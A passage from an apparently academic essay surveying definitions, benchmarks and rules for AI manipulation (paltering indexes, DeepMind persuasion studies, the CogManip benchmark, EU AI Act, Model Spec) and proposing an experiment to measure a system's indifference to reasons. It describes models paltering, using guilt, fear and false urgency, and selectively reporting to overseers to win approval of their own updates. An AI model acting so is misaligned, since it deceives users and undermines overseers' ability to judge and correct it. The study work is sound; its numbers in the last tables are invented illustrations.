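A swindler who lies consistently scores close to zero, although Klenk counts him as indifferent to reasons. A system that tells its overseer about the one error rate that improved and omits the one that got worse also scores close to zero, because it believes everything it tells her. Nor can the index detect a system that sends a careful overseer a full and accurate report only because full reports persuade her. The index could also err in the other direction. If a student asked a model for the best case for a view the model thinks false, its claims would depart from its beliefs even though it was helping her see the reasons for that view.

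Liang and colleagues partly fill the gap with a second measurement. They had a model label four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. In the shopping tests, all four became more common after the training, and paltering increased the most, by 57.8 percent. The estimated loss from a paltering answer also rose, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale of how well customers' choices served them. Asking models to reason step by step before answering made empty rhetoric and paltering more common.

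Paltering is closer to indifference to reasons than lying is, because it concerns which truths a speaker selects. But the labels depend on the wording of the answer, and people found them hard to apply. Agreement among human raters was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labelling model matched the majority of raters in 70 to 90 percent of cases, which is less impressive when the majority is often narrow.

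Testers could measure a model's beliefs better by asking more detailed questions. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) describes a method in which a tester asks a model how likely its answer is to be correct and, separately, how defensible it is. This could help testers find cases where a model argues hard for an answer it doubts. The method would not explain why a model mentioned only one of two facts it believes.

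### Definitions that combine several criteria

In 2021, Kenton and colleagues tried to cover more kinds of manipulation by combining criteria. They proposed that a language model manipulates someone if her response benefits the model and the model gets that response by bypassing her rational deliberation, giving her a faulty mental state, or putting her under pressure. They left out intent, which made the definition easier to apply to machines. But the definition is so broad that it could include harmless cases, such as a story that plays on the reader's emotions.

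Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, did not settle on one definition. They set out four features that a definition might use:

- **Incentive:** changing a person would increase the system's reward in training. A recommender system has such an incentive if it earns more clicks by making its users' tastes easier to predict.
- **Intent:** one can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will serve an objective, so that it doesn't influence people merely by accident.
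- **Covertness:** the person does not know how the system is trying to change her.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves her worse off.

Each feature has its difficulties. A system may have an incentive that it never acts on, and researchers do not agree on how to detect intent. Measuring harm requires comparing the person with how she would have been without the system. But people change anyway, sometimes for the worse, so someone has to decide which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because a person who knows about the influence is either persuaded, if she accepts it, or coerced, if she doesn't. Janice's case is a counterexample. Her father openly played on her guilt until she cancelled her trip, but she didn't welcome the influence and he left her free to go.

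None of the four features concerns whether the influencer chose a method in order to reveal reasons. Carroll and colleagues argue against treating all intentional influence as manipulation, using the example of a program that orders mathematics exercises to help pupils learn. The program has an incentive to change what pupils believe and may plan how to do it. The indifference account can explain why this is harmless, provided that the program chooses exercises because they help pupils understand the mathematics.

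Klenk objects to definitions, like the one from 2021, that count an influence as manipulative if it meets any one of several criteria. An error in any criterion becomes an error in the whole definition, so if some hidden influence is harmless, including "hidden" as a criterion will wrongly classify harmless cases as manipulation. These definitions also leave designers unsure what to do. A disclaimer may help against hidden influence but not against an appeal that overwhelms someone's judgement, so a designer who wants to prevent "manipulation" still has to ask which kind. Finally, if influences count as manipulative for different reasons, they may call for different ethical responses, but regulators usually want a single one.

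These are good objections to using a combined definition to explain what manipulation is. They are weaker against a set of tests, because testers can report the result for each criterion separately without claiming that the criteria have anything in common.

### Counting tactics in conversations with people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, defines manipulation more narrowly, as influencing a decision by deliberately circumventing or weakening the person's capacity to reason. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, how much it changed what people believed and did.

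Nine studies tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investment and health. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 and then either talked to the model or, in a comparison group, turned over cards with one-sided arguments. Afterwards they gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus for a campaign. The petitions and campaigns were fictitious, which participants learned only at the end.

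The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. For some participants, they told it to use specific manipulative tactics. For others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. Another model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the researchers had asked for tactics and in 8.8 percent when they hadn't.

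In the policy studies, both versions influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but did not differ significantly from each other. Participants who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, although this is only a correlation. In the investment studies, asking for tactics gave the model an extra advantage in strengthening people's views. In the health studies, the version without such instructions strengthened people's views less than the cards did.

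The policy result suggests that much of the model's influence came from something other than the eight tactics, most likely ordinary arguments. The researchers told the model to argue for one side, so it may have chosen nearly all its arguments for their effect. If so, most of its replies would be manipulative under the indifference account, even though more than 90 percent of those it gave without instructions to manipulate contained none of the tactics. Counting tactics can also be too strict, because an appeal to fear counts even when it reveals a reason, as a graphic warning about smoking may.

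Measuring how much people's opinions change doesn't show whether they were manipulated, because good arguments change opinions too. The researchers acknowledge this by calling the measurement "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy.

### Reading a model's plans

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a system's aims because it examines what the system writes before it replies. It defines manipulation as strategic, covert influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses a person's rational deliberation to serve the manipulator's goals. The benchmark contains 1,000 invented scenarios, divided equally among emotional support, unclear rules, civic questions, consumer advice and life planning.

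In each scenario, the tested model receives a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. It writes a private plan and a reply in each of four turns. GPT-4o plays the user, and another copy of GPT-4o reads the plans and replies and gives a score from 0 to 10 for each of 15 strategies, including fabrication, flattery, emotional blackmail and pretending to be neutral. The 13 tested models produced 13,000 conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 out of 150 points, significantly more than the other nine. GPT-5.4 was among the most capable models but scored lower, so capability does not seem to make manipulation inevitable.

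Yue and colleagues also had the judge score how well the simulated user resisted. Resistance scores fell as manipulation scores rose, with a correlation of −0.89. This correlation may overstate how well the strategies work, because the same judge gave both scores after reading the same conversation and may have inferred one from the other. The simulated user also had instructions to waver 30 to 60 percent of the time when the model targeted one of the user's weaknesses. Human annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations, and their scores correlated only moderately with the judge's, at 0.46.

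Reading the plans helps because it can show a judge that a model mentioned a fact only to win someone over. If the model also pretended to be neutral, two of the 15 strategies would apply, and the judge could penalize even a good argument. But a model that admitted to seeking approval, and used good arguments to get it, would probably score close to zero. The judge also has to trust that the written plan produced the reply, which is doubtful when models' explanations account for only part of their choices.

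Because the researchers gave every model a hidden goal and told it the user's weaknesses, the scores show how models pursue an assigned goal, but not whether they would try to reveal reasons without an incentive to do otherwise. In a further test, the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to give objective and complete information and to respect the user's autonomy. Its score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03, while GPT-5.4's influence on the simulated user barely changed.

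### The EU's AI Act and OpenAI's Model Spec

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A companion rule covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

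The law therefore considers technique, harm, and either aim or effect. The relevant aim is to distort behaviour, which is closer to the trickery account than to indifference. The ban doesn't cover a system that wins approval with good arguments, because the overseer can still make an informed decision. The harm requirement may be sensible for a law that carries heavy fines, but it would be too permissive as a rule for how an AI should treat its overseers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* uses a lower threshold in its tests, partly because causing participants significant harm would be unethical, and partly because small harms to many people may add up.

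OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, focuses more on a model's aims. The 2025 versions say that a model should never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and they list psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis as examples of steering. A model can break this rule even if the steering fails and harms no one.

This rule concerns whose goal the model pursues, whereas the indifference account concerns how an influencer chooses the means. The marketer who explains a medicine honestly in order to profit has her own agenda, but on Klenk's account she does not manipulate. If a user asks for help with her diet and an assistant shames her into eating better, the assistant may have no agenda of its own, but it chose shame because it is effective. The Model Spec's rule is stricter for decisions about the AI itself, because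 it forbids a system from campaigning for its own update even with good arguments.

The table compares how these definitions, tests and rules would treat a system that openly wants its update approved and sends a full, accurate report only because that will persuade its overseer.

| Definition, test or rule | What it mainly looks at | Would it object to the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues' definition | Technique and effect on the person's mind, plus benefit to the AI | No |
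| Carroll and colleagues' four features | Incentive, intent, covertness and harm | Only if incentive and intent are enough |
| Liang and colleagues' index | Whether claims follow beliefs | No |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | Technique and, separately, effect | No |
| Yue and colleagues' benchmark | Covert techniques, with the model's plan as evidence | Probably not |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Technique, effect and harm, with aim as an alternative to effect | No |
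| OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) | Aim, with techniques as examples | Yes, if the update is the system's own agenda |

The Model Spec has an advantage here only because it is a rule rather than a test, and applying it still requires someone to find out what the system was trying to do.

### An experiment on indifference to reasons

To measure indifference to reasons directly, researchers would have to vary how much a message reveals independently of how likely it is to win approval. They could then observe the system's choices rather than ask it to evaluate itself.

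Suppose a system does several weeks of simulated work for two overseers at a clinic. For each proposal, it can send either of them a full report or a short, favourable one. One overseer distrusts incomplete reports and approves 30 percentage points more proposals after a full report. The other dislikes bad news and approves 30 points fewer after one. The system can learn these habits from their past decisions. Both overseers must understand the reports equally well, since otherwise a candid system would have a good reason to treat them differently. Researchers check this by asking each overseer afterwards to state the facts for and against the proposal. Either overseer can state 80 percent of the relevant facts after reading the full report and 40 percent after reading the short one.

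Two systems might then behave as follows, again with invented numbers:

| Share of full reports sent to | Candid system | Approval-seeking system |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer who distrusts incomplete reports | 92% | 95% |
| The overseer who dislikes bad news | 90% | 15% |

A test with only the careful overseer would rank the approval-seeking system slightly higher. With both, researchers can estimate how much each system cares about approval. Let *s* be the share of full reports, Δ*R* the difference in how many relevant facts readers can state, and Δ*P* the difference in the chance of approval. A standard model of choice is

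$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = a\,\Delta R + b\,\Delta P, \qquad \lambda = \frac{b}{a}$$

Here *λ* is the weight the system gives to approval relative to revealing reasons. It is about 0.07 for the candid system and 5.2 for the approval-seeking one. Ten more points of approval would offset the reader missing another 52 percent of the relevant facts for the approval-seeking system, but less than 1 percent for the candid system.

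The researchers should also include pairs of equally informative reports that differ only in their chance of approval. Without these pairs, a system that screens out incomplete reports and then maximises approval could look candid. They should first try the method on models they have trained either to seek approval or to help readers understand, to confirm that the method can tell the two kinds apart.

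Several results would count against using the account as a standard, even if Klenk is right about what manipulation is. In a second stage, real people would use many versions of the system to judge proposals that the researchers know to be good or bad. The most damaging result would be that people approved as many bad proposals with low-*λ* versions as with equally capable high-*λ* versions, because choosing messages to reveal reasons would then not be protecting them. In the DeepMind studies, the model's use of tactics did not reliably predict its influence, which is some cause for concern.

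If counts of false claims and suspicious tactics predicted bad approvals as well as *λ* did, designers could use those simpler tests and ignore aims. *λ* would also be less useful if it changed greatly when the researchers reworded the task or moved it from a clinic to a bank, because a low value in testing would then be weak evidence about the system in use.

The researchers also need people to decide which facts are relevant before they can measure how much a report reveals. Several groups, including doctors, patients and the clinic's managers, could each make a list. If the same systems looked candid by every list, the measurement would not depend much on whose values the researchers had used. If a system looked candid by the managers' list but indifferent by the patients', the researchers would have to decide whose reasons count before they could say whether it was manipulating anyone.
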